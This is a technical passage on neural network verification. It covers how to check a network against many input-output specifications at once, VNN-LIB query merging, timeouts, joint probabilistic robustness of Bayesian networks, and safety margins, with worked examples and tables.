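The comparison sign comes before the two things it compares, so `(>= X[0] 0.9)` means that the input is at least 0.9. The first `and` block describes a violation of A and the second a violation of B. For f(x) = x, no input fits either block, so the query is unsatisfiable and the function meets both specifications. (The type `real` permits the verifier to treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, although a deployed network rounds its arithmetic.)

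The merged query has the same network declaration but different assertions:

```
(assert (or (and (>= X[0] 0.9) (<= X[0] 1.1))
            (and (>= X[0] 1.9) (<= X[0] 2.1))))
(assert (or (< Y[0] 0.7) (> Y[0] 1.3)
            (< Y[0] 1.7) (> Y[0] 2.3)))
```

Every number is either above 1.3 or below 1.7, so the second assertion is always true and any allowed input counts as a counterexample. The two files contain the same eight inequalities and differ only in how they group them. The mistake is easy to make because VNN-LIB files conventionally list input bounds before output bounds, and anyone who keeps to that layout with two specifications writes the merged query.

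### Why the tools invite merging

Many interfaces accept one set of input constraints and one set of output constraints. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) defines a query as a network, a conjunction of constraints on its inputs and a conjunction of constraints on its outputs. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes VNN-LIB similarly, with a single box of inputs. A user with k pairs of input and output constraints must either call such a tool k times or merge the pairs into one.

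The format is more permissive than that description suggests. In *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025) point out that it allows any Boolean combination of linear constraints, but that most verifiers are optimised for output conditions that use only "and" or only "or". The 2026 competition allowed several boxes of inputs in one specification. Allowing several boxes doesn't by itself prevent merging, because if the output conditions are listed separately after the boxes, every condition still applies to every box.

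One competition benchmark, NN4Sys, keeps each input set paired with its own safe set. Some of its networks are learned indexes, which predict where a database stores a record. Their specification is a collection of input intervals, each with its own output interval.

### The cost of a bounding box

Enclosing two input sets in one box can add many inputs that neither specification covers, even when the safe sets are identical. Suppose that two specifications cover the inputs [0, 1] and [9, 10], and both require an output of at least 0. The smallest interval that contains both input sets is [0, 10], and four-fifths of that interval is outside both sets.

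The function f(x) = |x − 5| − 3 meets both specifications, with outputs between 1 and 2 on each interval. It fails on the bounding box because f(5) = −3, even though neither specification covers the input 5. A verifier could cut the box at 1 and 9 and discard the middle, but it would then be running the two original searches.

The waste grows with the number of input dimensions. Two squares with sides of length 1, in opposite corners of a square with sides of length 10, fill 2% of it. The same arrangement with cubes fills 0.2%.

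The larger box also makes the proof harder, so checking two smaller boxes separately can be easier than checking one large box. A small ReLU network can compute this function as ReLU(x − 5) + ReLU(5 − x) − 3. On [0, 1], the first unit is always 0 and the second lies between 4 and 5, so tracking each unit's range is enough to prove that the output is at least 1. On [0, 10], each unit ranges from 0 to 5, and the same method gives an output range of −3 to 7.

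The safeNLP benchmark keeps its specifications separate. Each specification starts with a sentence, whose rewordings with the same meaning are turned into vectors of 30 numbers. The input set is the smallest box around those vectors, and a small classifier must assign everything in it to the positive class. All 1,080 specifications share this requirement, but each has its own box and a 20-second limit. A single box around all the sentences could easily include vectors of sentences from the negative class.

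### Exact ways to save work

Separate searches repeat some work, and there are several ways to reduce the repetition without changing what the list demands.

**Specifications with the same safe set can share a query.** The 10,000 MNIST test images need only ten queries, one per digit, if each query lists about a thousand boxes. The verifier still has to search 10,000 boxes, but it starts up only ten times. Ladner and colleagues measured a start-up overhead of 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN, which adds up to more than 15 hours over 10,000 runs and less than a minute over ten. A tool that stayed loaded between queries would save this time without grouping, and the organisers are considering a batch mode. However, one counterexample ends the query for the whole group, which shows that one image fails but leaves the other 999 or so undecided.

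**Specifications with the same input set can be grouped.** The verifier can then compute the possible outputs once and compare them with every safe set. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) give an example where the verifier did not do this. They wanted to prove that a neural network with over 20,000 nodes keeps a car on the road in a crosswind, which required a certain combination of the network's inputs and output to stay between −1.25 and 1.25. Their verifier, Marabou, accepted only conjunctions, so they wrote one query for values that are too high and another for values that are too low, with the same inputs in both. The property holds only if neither query has a solution. A verifier that supports "or" in the output condition could take a single query for "too high or too low" and reuse its bounds.

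Searching overlapping input sets separately covers the overlap twice. A verifier can avoid this by splitting the sets into cells according to which requirements apply. Suppose T₁ = [0, 6] requires an output of at least 0, and T₂ = [4, 10] requires an output of at most 5. This gives three cells: below 4, where only the first requirement applies; from 4 to 6, where both apply; and above 6, where only the second applies. The pointwise safe set R(x) is constant on each cell, so an ordinary query is exact there.

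As with the safe predictors described earlier, the number of cells can grow exponentially, up to 2ᵏ − 1 for k specifications, or 1,023 for ten. The shape of the cells is often a bigger obstacle, because removing one box from another can leave a region that takes up to two boxes per input dimension to cover exactly. That is at most 10 boxes for a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, but up to 1,568 for an image with 784 pixels. For images, searching the overlap twice usually takes less computation.

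**Sharing bounds between input sets.** Any bound that holds on a set also holds on its subsets. A verifier can therefore compute bounds on the hidden units once, for a box that contains several overlapping input sets, and start each separate search from those bounds. Each specification keeps its own safe set, so the result is still exact if the search then tightens the bounds. But bounds from a much larger box may be too loose to help, as with [0, 10] above.

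### Putting the logic into the network

It is even possible to express joint satisfaction through the narrowest interface, with one box of inputs and one inequality on the output. The trick is to add layers that compute whether the specifications hold. For A and B, these layers would compute

g(x) = min( max(|x − 1| − 0.1, 0.3 − |f(x) − 1|), max(|x − 2| − 0.1, 0.3 − |f(x) − 2|) ).

In each "max", the first entry is positive when x lies outside the input set, and the second is non-negative when the output lies in the safe set. For a continuous f, both specifications hold exactly when g(x) ≥ 0 throughout the bounding box [0.9, 2.1]. Inputs in the box that neither specification covers can't make g negative, whatever the output. For f(x) = x again, g is 0.3 at x = 1. At x = 1.5, which neither specification covers, g is 0.4 and would be at least that for any output.

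Boetius and Leue provide what this construction needs. They show that ReLU units can compute minima, maxima and absolute values exactly, and they let the added layers read the network's input as well as its output. Competition benchmarks already use the second technique. In LinearizeNN, the acceptable output depends on the input, so the benchmark's creators added a connection that copies the input to the end of the network.

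This construction adds a few units to the network per specification and gives the verifier a much larger region to search. For 10,000 images, the box would have to cover most of the space of possible images, and the verifier would have to split the box until it had isolated the individual balls. The construction suits a handful of specifications on a network with few inputs.

Afzal and colleagues add layers to the network to encode complicated output conditions on a single input set. If each condition has the form Lᵢ ≤ 0, then all of them hold exactly when ReLU(L₁) + … + ReLU(Lₙ) ≤ 0. For mixtures of "and" and "or", the added layers need a number of units proportional to the length of the condition, while a plain list of alternatives can grow exponentially. The encoding of mixtures is slightly inexact. A proof for the extended network always carries over to the original, but a counterexample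 may be spurious by a small margin. Afzal and colleagues saw no such counterexamples in their experiments.

A specification's conditions can also involve the network's confidence. "Relaxed robustness", for example, allows a wrong class if the confidence in it is below a threshold. Confidence is computed with softmax, which most verifiers handle badly, so the condition is replaced with a linear one on the logits. If the threshold is 80%, a wrong class is acceptable when its logit leads the next highest by less than −ln(100/80 − 1), or about 1.39. This guarantees that the confidence is below 80%, but a larger lead doesn't guarantee that it is above 80%. With ten classes, a lead of 1.39 could mean a confidence of only 31%, so the verifier may report a violation that the original condition would have allowed.

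The experiments covered 8,870 combinations of network and property, with networks of up to 138 million parameters. On MNIST, Marabou timed out less often with the added layers than with the same conditions written directly as constraints. α,β-CROWN with the added layers did better still, but the experiments can't separate the effect of the encoding from the strength of the tool, because α,β-CROWN has no interface for writing such conditions directly. Marabou ran out of memory on many of the larger networks, so the comparison covers only MNIST. Each test had a single input set, so the experiments do not show how well added layers work for a list of specifications for different inputs.

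Agate, a new tool in the 2026 competition, also turns a whole query into a single network. It scored zero, but a bug corrupted the counterexamples it reported, so the score is little evidence for or against the approach.

### What current tools and formats support

The first version of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar, and developers wrote parsers that accepted slightly different files. The files were also long. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) mentions a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics and a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. At that rate, a list of 10,000 images would take about 20 million lines.

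Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and a precise meaning for every query. It also allows several networks in one file, and users can mark two of them as equal so that a verifier can share bounds between them. Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition was available in version 2.0. The tools could read most of these files and used the old version when they could not. The organisers aim to move entirely to version 2.0 next year.

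The best tools now solve most of the competition's problems. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94%. An instance is one specification for one network, with its own time limit, so a hundred images normally count as a hundred separate results. The competition therefore mostly measures how well tools perform the individual searches, and users have to combine the results themselves.

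Two higher-level languages help with that. In Vehicle, a user writes the robustness property once and applies it to a whole dataset of images and labels, which produces a list with one true or false value per image. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, explain how the language's compiler keeps specifications separate. It turns an "and" between two properties into a branching point in a tree, with separate queries on each branch, and it turns each "for all" into a search for a counterexample. It can't handle statements that nest "for all" and "there exists", because verifiers can't check them, but joint satisfaction needs only "for all".

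CAISAR, the platform Alberti and colleagues describe, can likewise apply one property to every labelled image in a file, and it translates the result for nine verifiers. Both languages keep each label attached to its image, so a user who follows the standard pattern never writes a cross-requirement.

### When one search times out

A search can also end without an answer. The joint result then follows from three rules:

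- If any search finds a valid counterexample, the network violates the list, however many other searches time out.
- If every search ends in a proof, the network satisfies the list.
- In all other cases, the joint result is undecided.

Suppose a verifier proves 99 of 100 specifications and times out on the last. Calling the network either robust or non-robust to all 100 would be unjustified. Dropping the undecided specification without saying so would change the claim. An accurate report would be "99 proved, none violated, 1 undecided after 1,000 seconds; joint satisfaction undecided", along with the names of the undecided specification and the tool.

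Timeouts can be common enough to affect comparisons between networks. For a benchmark in the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 searches, 2,994 timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, those searches took about 35 days of computing time. The table shows two of the networks, both trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

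| Network | Proved robust | Timed out | Possible range for the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

The narrower network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher. But the wider network could be better if most of the undecided images turned out to be robust, so certified accuracy alone can rank two networks in the wrong order.

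Because the searches are independent, an engineer can rerun only the undecided ones, with more time, smaller boxes or a different verifier. If a grouped query times out, it makes sense to split the group first, since some of its members may be easy to prove. Proofs from different tools can all count towards the joint claim, but a single false proof would invalidate it. According to Ladner and colleagues, eight of the thirteen tools each returned between 1 and 955 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The report should therefore record which tool proved each specification.

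Some counterexamples are borderline because of rounding. The organisers of the 2026 competition required the reported input to lie exactly within the input set, then ran the network on it. If the output missed the required region by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but they did not treat the result as evidence against another tool's proof. A joint report can follow this practice by listing such cases as undecided.

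## The probability that one network meets every specification

A network with fixed weights either meets every specification or does not. When networks are drawn from a posterior, some may meet them all while others may not, so we ask for the probability that a drawn network meets every specification.

For each specification i, let Hᵢ be the set of weights whose networks meet it:

Hᵢ = { w : fʷ(x) ∈ Sᵢ for every x ∈ Tᵢ }.

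*Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* calls this the maximal safe set of weights, and shows that P_safe(Tᵢ, Sᵢ) is simply the posterior probability of Hᵢ. Call that probability Pᵢ. A network meets the whole list when its weights lie in all of these sets, so joint probabilistic robustness is

P_joint = Prob over w ~ p(w | D) that w ∈ H₁ ∩ … ∩ Hₖ.

The merged specification's safe weight set lies inside H₁ ∩ … ∩ Hₖ, so its probability is at most P_joint. If the merged safe set S* is empty, the safe weight set is empty too.

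### What the separate probabilities imply

People often have the separate probabilities Pᵢ but not P_joint. The separate values limit the joint one without determining it.

A share 1 − Pᵢ of the posterior fails specification i. The share that fails at least one specification is therefore at most the sum of these shares, and the rest of the posterior meets them all. In the other direction, the networks that meet the whole list are among those that meet any one specification. Together these facts give

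max(0, P₁ + … + Pₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ P_joint ≤ min(P₁, …, Pₖ).

This is the formula for union robust accuracy again, with shares of the posterior in place of shares of test images.

P_joint equals the upper limit when the networks that meet the hardest specification also meet all the others. It equals P₁ + … + Pₖ − (k − 1) when no network fails more than one specification. If every network in the posterior fails at least one specification, P_joint is zero.

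If a network drawn from the posterior meets each of ten specifications with probability 0.98, it meets all ten with probability at least 1 − 10 × 0.02 = 0.80. With fifty such specifications, this lower bound falls to zero, because a different 2% of the posterior could fail each one. To guarantee a joint probability of 0.95 for 10,000 images, each image would need a probability of 0.999995.

Multiplying the probabilities of meeting each specification assumes that these events are independent. Under that assumption, a network would meet fifty specifications, each with probability 0.98, with probability 0.36. There is usually no reason to expect independence, because all the specifications apply to the same drawn weights.

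The product applies to a system that draws a new network for each request. Suppose it receives one input from each of the k input sets. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* shows that the probability of a safe output at any single input in Tᵢ is at least Pᵢ. The draws are independent, so all k outputs are safe with probability at least P₁ × … × Pₖ. For a system that draws one network and keeps it, the relevant probability is P_joint.

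### Five equally likely networks

Take f(x) = wx again, but let w be 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.3 with equal probability. Specifications A and B are the ones from the earlier example, and a third specification C has the same input set as A:

- A has T = [0.9, 1.1] and S = [0.7, 1.3].
- B has T = [1.9, 2.1] and S = [1.7, 2.3].
- C has T = [0.9, 1.1] and S = [0.9, 1.6].

Since w is positive, the smallest and largest outputs occur at the ends of each input set. A network therefore meets A when 0.9w ≥ 0.7 and 1.1w ≤ 1.3, that is, when w is between about 0.778 and 1.182. The range for B is about 0.895 to 1.095, and for C it is 1 to about 1.455.

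| w | Meets A | Meets B | Meets C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | yes | no | no |
| 0.9 | yes | yes | no |
| 1.0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1.1 | yes | no | yes |
| 1.3 | no | no | yes |
| Probability | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The network with w = 1.1 only just fails B, with an output of 2.31 at the input 2.1.

| Specifications | Joint probability | Limits from the separate probabilities | Product | Merged specification |
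|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.32 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| B and C | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.192 | 0 |

For A and B, the joint probability equals its upper limit because both networks that meet B also meet A. For A and C, it equals its lower limit because no network fails both. For B and C, it falls between the limits. The product of the separate probabilities is too low for A and B and too high for A and C, so it isn't a reliably conservative estimate.

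Merging gives the right answer for A and C because they share an input set. The merged safe set is [0.9, 1.3], and the networks with w = 1.0 and w = 1.1 keep their outputs inside it. Every list that combines B with A or C has an empty merged safe set, so its merged probability is zero.

### Adding up boxes of safe weights

A list of five weights is easy to check. A Gaussian posterior covers infinitely many, and nobody can compute the sets Hᵢ exactly for a network of realistic size. Wicker and colleagues instead find parts of a safe weight set and add up their probabilities. Their lower-bound algorithm for one specification works as follows:

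1. Sample a weight vector w from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it that lets each weight vary by a chosen margin, usually a multiple of that weight's standard deviation.
3. Compute an output range that contains fʷ(x) for every input x in T and every w in the box.
4. If the whole range lies in S, keep the box, since every network in it meets the specification.
5. Repeat, then add up the posterior probabilities of the boxes kept.

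Step 3 is interval bound propagation, except that the weights have ranges as well as the inputs and unit values. The product of a weight and a unit value is smallest and largest at endpoints of their ranges, so the algorithm computes the four products of endpoints and keeps the smallest and largest. With w between 0.95 and 1.05 and x between 1.9 and 2.1, the products are 1.805, 1.995, 1.995 and 2.205, so the output range is 1.805 to 2.205, which lies inside B's safe set. Linear bound propagation, which tracks sloping bounds, usually gives tighter ranges but takes longer.

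Step 5 is easy when the weights are independent Gaussians under the posterior, as they are in many approximations. The probability of a box is then the product of each weight's probability of falling in its interval.

The joint version changes only step 4, which now keeps a box only if it passes the test for all k specifications, each with its own Tᵢ and Sᵢ. Every network in such a box meets every specification, so the total probability of the kept boxes is a sound lower bound on P_joint if the boxes don't overlap. This version is derived from the method of Wicker and colleagues, which certifies one specification at a time.

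Weight boxes in which every network fails give an upper bound on P_safe. For a single specification, Wicker and colleagues attack the sampled network to find a bad input in T, then propagate that input together with the weight box. If the whole output range lies outside S, every network in the box violates the specification at that input. The upper bound is 1 minus the probability of all such boxes.

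For the joint upper bound, also derived here from the published method, a box counts as unsafe if every network in it violates at least one specification on the list. One bad input for one specification is enough for a box to count as unsafe. Each box counts once, however many specifications its networks violate.

Suppose w in the example has a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The margin is 0.05, and the algorithm samples the weights 1.00, 0.83 and 1.17.

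| Weight box | Probability | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.383 | safe | safe |
| 0.78 to 0.88 | 0.101 | safe | unsafe at x = 1.9 |
| 1.12 to 1.22 | 0.101 | undecided | unsafe at x = 2.1 |

Only the first box is safe for both specifications, so P_joint is at least 0.383. The other two are unsafe for B, so P_joint is at most 1 − 0.202 = 0.798. The true value is 0.683, the probability that w lies between 0.895 and 1.095.

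The choice of bad input can determine whether a box is decided. For the third box, the input 2.1 gives outputs from 2.352 to 2.562, which are all too high for B. The input 1.9 gives outputs from 2.128 to 2.318, some of which are safe, so using 1.9 instead would have left the box undecided.

Certifying A and B separately and then combining the results with the general formula would have given only the trivial lower bound of 0, because the boxes certify 0.484 for A and 0.383 for B, and 0.484 + 0.383 − 1 is negative. Testing both specifications on each box gives a lower bound of 0.383 from the same three samples.

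The joint count is never worse than the combination when both use the same non-overlapping boxes. Let M be the total probability of the boxes and Lᵢ the probability of those that pass test i. The boxes that fail test i have probability M − Lᵢ, so those that pass every test have probability at least M − [(M − L₁) + … + (M − Lₖ)] = L₁ + … + Lₖ − (k − 1)M. Since M is at most 1, this is at least L₁ + … + Lₖ − (k − 1), the bound from the combination.

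Joint certification takes up to k propagations per box, but the sampling and the probability calculation happen only once. Specifications with the same input set, such as A and C, can share a propagation. For the lower bound, the algorithm can drop a box after its first failed test, so it should start with the specification that fails most often.

Boxes around random samples can overlap, so adding their probabilities can count some networks twice. Subtracting the probability of every pairwise overlap from the total gives a lower bound on the probability of their union, by an inequality due to Bonferroni. The overlap of two boxes is a box, so its probability is easy to compute. The formula in the 2023 preprint has the signs of these terms reversed. The upper bound on P_joint needs the same correction, because double-counting unsafe networks would make it too low.

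### How tight the bounds are

The weight-box method gives weak bounds for large networks. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, by Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, illustrates this with a network that has 1,000 weights and a box that allows each weight three standard deviations either way. A single weight stays within that range with a probability of 99.73%, but all 1,000 do so with a probability of only about 7%, so the box certifies only about 7% of the posterior even if every network in it is safe.

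The boxes have to be larger, because the number of boxes needed at the same size grows exponentially with the number of weights. A network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and 10 outputs has 101,770 weights and biases. For one box to hold half of the network's posterior, every weight needs a margin of about 4.5 standard deviations. The verifier must then prove that all the networks in that box are safe, including those in which thousands of weights take extreme values at once.

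Batten and colleagues therefore let the boxes grow. Their first method, pure iterative expansion, starts with a small box around each sample and widens it in equal steps until the safety test fails. In the example, a box around w = 1 that widens by 0.025 at a time reaches 0.925 to 1.075 before B fails. That box holds 0.547 of the posterior, compared with 0.383 for the fixed box. If only A were tested, the box could reach 0.825 to 1.175. A joint version has to stop as soon as any specification fails, so the strictest one limits the size of the box.

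The second method also uses the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights. It extends the box further in directions that leave the output unchanged or move it away from the edge of the safe set. On one CIFAR-10 image, this raised the certified probability from 36.5% to 97.8%.

The gradient method assumes a safe set with a single inequality. With several specifications, a change that helps one may harm another. Raising w in the example moves the outputs for B away from the lower limit of 1.7 but towards the upper limit of 2.3. A version of the method that handles all the specifications together could extend the box further only in directions that don't move the outputs closer to violating any inequality, and there may be few such directions when there are many inequalities.

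Batten and colleagues compared the three methods, giving each the same number of bound calculations per image. The table gives the average certified lower bound on P_safe. The first number in a network's name is its number of hidden layers, and the second is the number of units in each.

| Network | Radius | Fixed boxes | Expanding boxes | Expansion with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1×128 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
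| MNIST 1×256 | 0.025 | 22.0% | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| MNIST 1×512 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| MNIST 2×50 | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| MNIST 2×150 | 0.001 | 49.8% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| MNIST 2×512 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| MNIST 2×1024 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Expansion more than doubled the bound for the networks with one hidden layer, but none of the methods certified anything for the largest network. For most networks, a gap remained between the certified bounds and estimates from sampled networks. Six of the MNIST networks had narrow posteriors, with standard deviations of about 0.00001, so networks sampled from each posterior were nearly identical.

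These averages are of little use for estimating a joint bound. For the 1×256 network, 89.1% of the correctly classified images had a certified probability above 99.9% or below 0.1%, so few were near the average of 51.2%. A joint bound from the same boxes can't exceed the lowest bound for any single image, so for the full set of test images it would be below 0.1%.

The comparison also uncovered an error in the code for the 2020 paper. The paper's formula correctly computes the probability of each box before adding, but the code merged each weight's intervals across all the boxes before multiplying. Suppose two independent weights are each equally likely to fall in the lower or upper half of their range. One safe box covers the lower half of both weights and another covers the upper half of both, so their total probability is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The code would merge the intervals into the full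 range of each weight and return 1 × 1 = 1, which includes two combinations that no test has covered. This is the bounding-box mistake from the previous section in weight space, and here it makes the result unsound.

The same caution applies to the aircraft results in the 2023 preprint. Wicker and colleagues describe networks with about 5,000 parameters, five samples and a margin of 2.5 standard deviations. By their own formula, five boxes with that margin hold less than 10⁻²⁶ of a Gaussian posterior, so they can't give a lower bound of 0.98. Either the description of the settings or the reported bounds must be wrong. Batten and colleagues examined only the 2020 code, so it is unclear whether the preprint has the same error.

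Wicker and colleagues note that even with more samples, their bounds need not converge to the true probability, because the output ranges are too wide. Splitting undecided boxes would help, but it would sharply increase computing time. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) uses a similar subdivision strategy, which takes account of the boundary between safe and unsafe regions. In the example, splitting the box from 1.12 to 1.22 at 1.18 would settle A for the lower part. In a network with 100,000 weights, however, each box could be split along any of 100,000 dimensions.

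### Testing sampled networks

A much simpler approach is to draw networks from the posterior, check each one with any ordinary verifier, and use the share that pass to estimate the probability. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* does this for one property at a time.

For the joint probability, test all k specifications on each sampled network and count the network only if it passes every test. This too is a derivation from the published method. Each network still gives a single yes or no, so the statistics are the same as for one specification. By Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate from n networks is within θ of the true probability, with a confidence of at least 1 − γ, if

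n ≥ ln(2/γ) / (2θ²).

Estimating this probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 sampled networks, regardless of the number of specifications or weights. More specifications can require more verification runs, up to 7,380 for ten, but checking a network can stop as soon as it fails one specification.

Estimating the ten probabilities separately takes more networks for the same overall confidence, because each estimate may be wrong with a probability of only 0.005. This requires 1,199 networks, and the same networks can be used for all ten specifications. However, combining the estimates loses a great deal of precision. If all ten estimates are 0.98, each true probability could be as low as 0.93, so the general formula guarantees a joint probability of only 10 × 0.93 − 9 = 0.30, while the upper limit is 1. Recording which networks pass all ten tests would give the joint probability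 to within 0.05. Estimating the joint probability as well as the ten separate ones takes 1,218 networks, only 19 more.

Fewer networks need to be tested when the probability is close to 0 or 1. Cardelli and colleagues' paper on statistical guarantees gives a method that updates the required number after every sample and stops when enough networks have been tested. For an error of 0.075 and a confidence of 92.5%, the fixed formula requires 292 networks, while this method needs at most 181 once the data show that the probability is at least 0.9. If an engineer decides in advance to test 299 networks and all of them pass every test, P_joint is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence.

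A verifier may time out on some of the sampled networks. Under the rules from the previous section, each network then passes the list, violates it or remains undecided. Suppose that 600 of 738 networks pass, 100 violate at least one specification and 38 are undecided. The share that passes is 0.813, and the share that passes or is undecided is 0.864. With 0.05 allowed for sampling error on each side, P_joint lies between 0.76 and 0.91 with 95% confidence. Counting the undecided networks as failures would give a valid lower limit but not a valid upper one.

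Using attacks instead of a verifier weakens the claim, because the share of networks that survive the attacks tends to overstate P_joint. Cardelli and colleagues used formal verification only for small changes to one part of an image, because their verifier did not scale further. They used attacks for whole images.

Wicker and colleagues object that statistical guarantees may not be enough where safety is critical, since they have a small chance of being wrong. The weight-box bounds have no such chance of error. But for the largest MNIST network in the table above, the weight-box lower bound is zero, while 738 sampled networks would estimate the probability to within 0.05, with a 5% chance of error, if the verifier could settle each one. For most networks of useful size, sampling is more informative. Sampling 2,902 networks instead would reduce the chance of error to one in a million.

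Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a common way to train Bayesian networks, returns a finite set of weight vectors. If the deployed model consists of only those vectors, testing each one gives P_joint exactly, as in the example with five weights. The result applies only to that finite set, which may be a poor approximation of the true posterior.

### One decision from the whole posterior

Decision robustness is easier to combine because the averaging over the posterior happens before the comparison with the safe set, which makes the decision ŷ(x) a single fixed function of the input x. As with an ordinary network, each specification either holds or fails, so we can determine whether both hold by checking each one, without knowing how separate probabilities overlap.

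In the example with five weights, the average of w is 1.02, so the decision is ŷ(x) = 1.02x. For inputs from 0.9 to 1.1, the decision lies between 0.918 and 1.122, which satisfies both A and C. For inputs from 1.9 to 2.1, it lies between 1.938 and 2.142, which satisfies B. The decision meets all three specifications, although only one of the five networks does.

The difference can be even larger. If w is 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability, neither network meets B, so the probability that one network meets both A and B is zero. The average of the two networks is the identity function, which meets both specifications.

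Weight boxes can also certify decisions. Wicker and colleagues compute the worst output in each box, average these values by probability, and assume the worst possible output for the part of the posterior outside the boxes. Suppose the boxes hold 90% of the posterior, and the true class has a softmax output of at least 0.7 throughout them. The true class's average output is at least 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, even if its output is 0 everywhere else. No other class can average more than 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.37, so the decision is correct. Unlike the bound on P_safe, this calculation uses every box, including those that contain unsafe networks.

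Each specification can have its own boxes, or even its own verification method, because all the proofs concern the same decision function. With statistical tests, however, the chances of error can add up. If ten tests each have a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a decision, the chance of at least one error could be as high as 50%. Limiting each test's chance of error to 0.5% keeps the total to at most 5%.

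*Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) certifies decisions differently, by bounding the average softmax output layer by layer with a generalisation of the Lagrange multipliers used in optimisation. For a Bayesian network trained on MNIST, this raised the share of images with a certified decision from 60.2% to 74.6%. Because one decision function classifies all the images, it meets the specifications for all of that 74.6% at once. A similar share of images with P_safe above 0.98 would not show this, since a different 2% of the posterior could fail on each image.

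## Reporting margins, profiles and averages

Engineers also report the smallest margin in a list, a separate result for each specification, or a weighted average, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close a model came to failing and a joint probability doesn't show which specification is hardest for the model to meet. These summaries avoid cross-requirements because each compares the outputs for Tᵢ only with Sᵢ.

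### The smallest margin

The margin of a specification is the smallest distance from its outputs to the edge of its safe set S. If some outputs lie outside S, the margin is negative, and its size is the distance from S to the output farthest outside it. The joint margin is the smallest margin in the list.

For functions of the form f(x) = wx and the specifications A and B from the earlier examples, the margins are:

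| w | Margin for A | Margin for B | Joint margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.02 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 1.3 | −0.13 | −0.43 | −0.43 |

The functions with w = 0.9 and w = 1.0 both meet A and B, but the joint margin shows that the one with w = 0.9 only just does. If an engineer rounds the weights to save memory, and this changes each output by up to 0.05, the function with w = 1.0 still meets both specifications, but the one with w = 0.9 may not. In general, a model with a positive joint margin still meets every specification on the list under any output error smaller than that margin.

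When a model meets every specification in the list, its joint margin is also the smallest distance from f(x) to the edge of the pointwise safe set R(x). This is because R(x) is the intersection of the safe sets that apply at x, so the shortest way out of R(x) is the shortest way out of any one of those sets. If the merged safe set is empty, it has no edge, so this distance can't be measured for it.

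Control engineers have used such margins for years. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) presents a tool that computes them while a machine runs. Users write requirements in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about measurements over time. In one example, a controller's response must stay at or below 1.1. A response that peaks 0.048 below the limit has a margin of +0.048, and one that overshoots by 0.198 has a margin of −0.198. The logic takes the larger margin for "or" and the smaller for "and", so the margin for a list of requirements that must all hold is the smallest of their individual margins.

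The rule for "or" can fail to give a margin when a requirement has a condition. "If x is in T, then f(x) is in S" means the same as "x is outside T or f(x) is in S", so the rule returns the larger of two distances, one for the input and one for the output. The function g from the section on separate checks is built this way. Its sign is right, but its size is not a margin. For f(x) = x, the smallest value of g between 0.9 and 2.1 is 0.1, at the uncovered input 1.2, although the joint margin is 0.2.

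Measured violations can shrink too. A faulty function that returned 1.4 at the input 1.09 would miss A's safe set by 0.1, but g would be only −0.01, because moving the input by 0.01 would take it to the edge of A's input set. Yamaguchi and colleagues include a variant that holds the inputs fixed and measures only the outputs. In one of their examples, it changes a reported violation from −1 to −2.

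### Units and scaling

The smallest of several margins means little if the margins have different units. Suppose a plant has a temperature margin of 2 °C and a pressure margin of 0.5 bar. The smaller number is 0.5, so pressure appears to be the weak point. The same pressure margin is 50 in kilopascals, which makes temperature appear to be the weak point.

*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) points out this limitation and suggests dividing each quantity by its known operating range. If the temperature can vary by 100 °C and the pressure by 10 bar, the margins become 0.02 and 0.05. The result then depends on the chosen ranges instead of the units, so a report should state the ranges. Rescaling can also change which of two behaviours has the lower margin. In *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023), the range can depend on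 the behaviour, so the behaviour with the lower rescaled margin isn't always closer to a violation in the original units.

Multiplying the weights and biases of a classifier's final layer by 10 multiplies every logit margin by 10 without changing any prediction. Comparing two networks by their logit margins can therefore favor one only because its logits have a larger scale.

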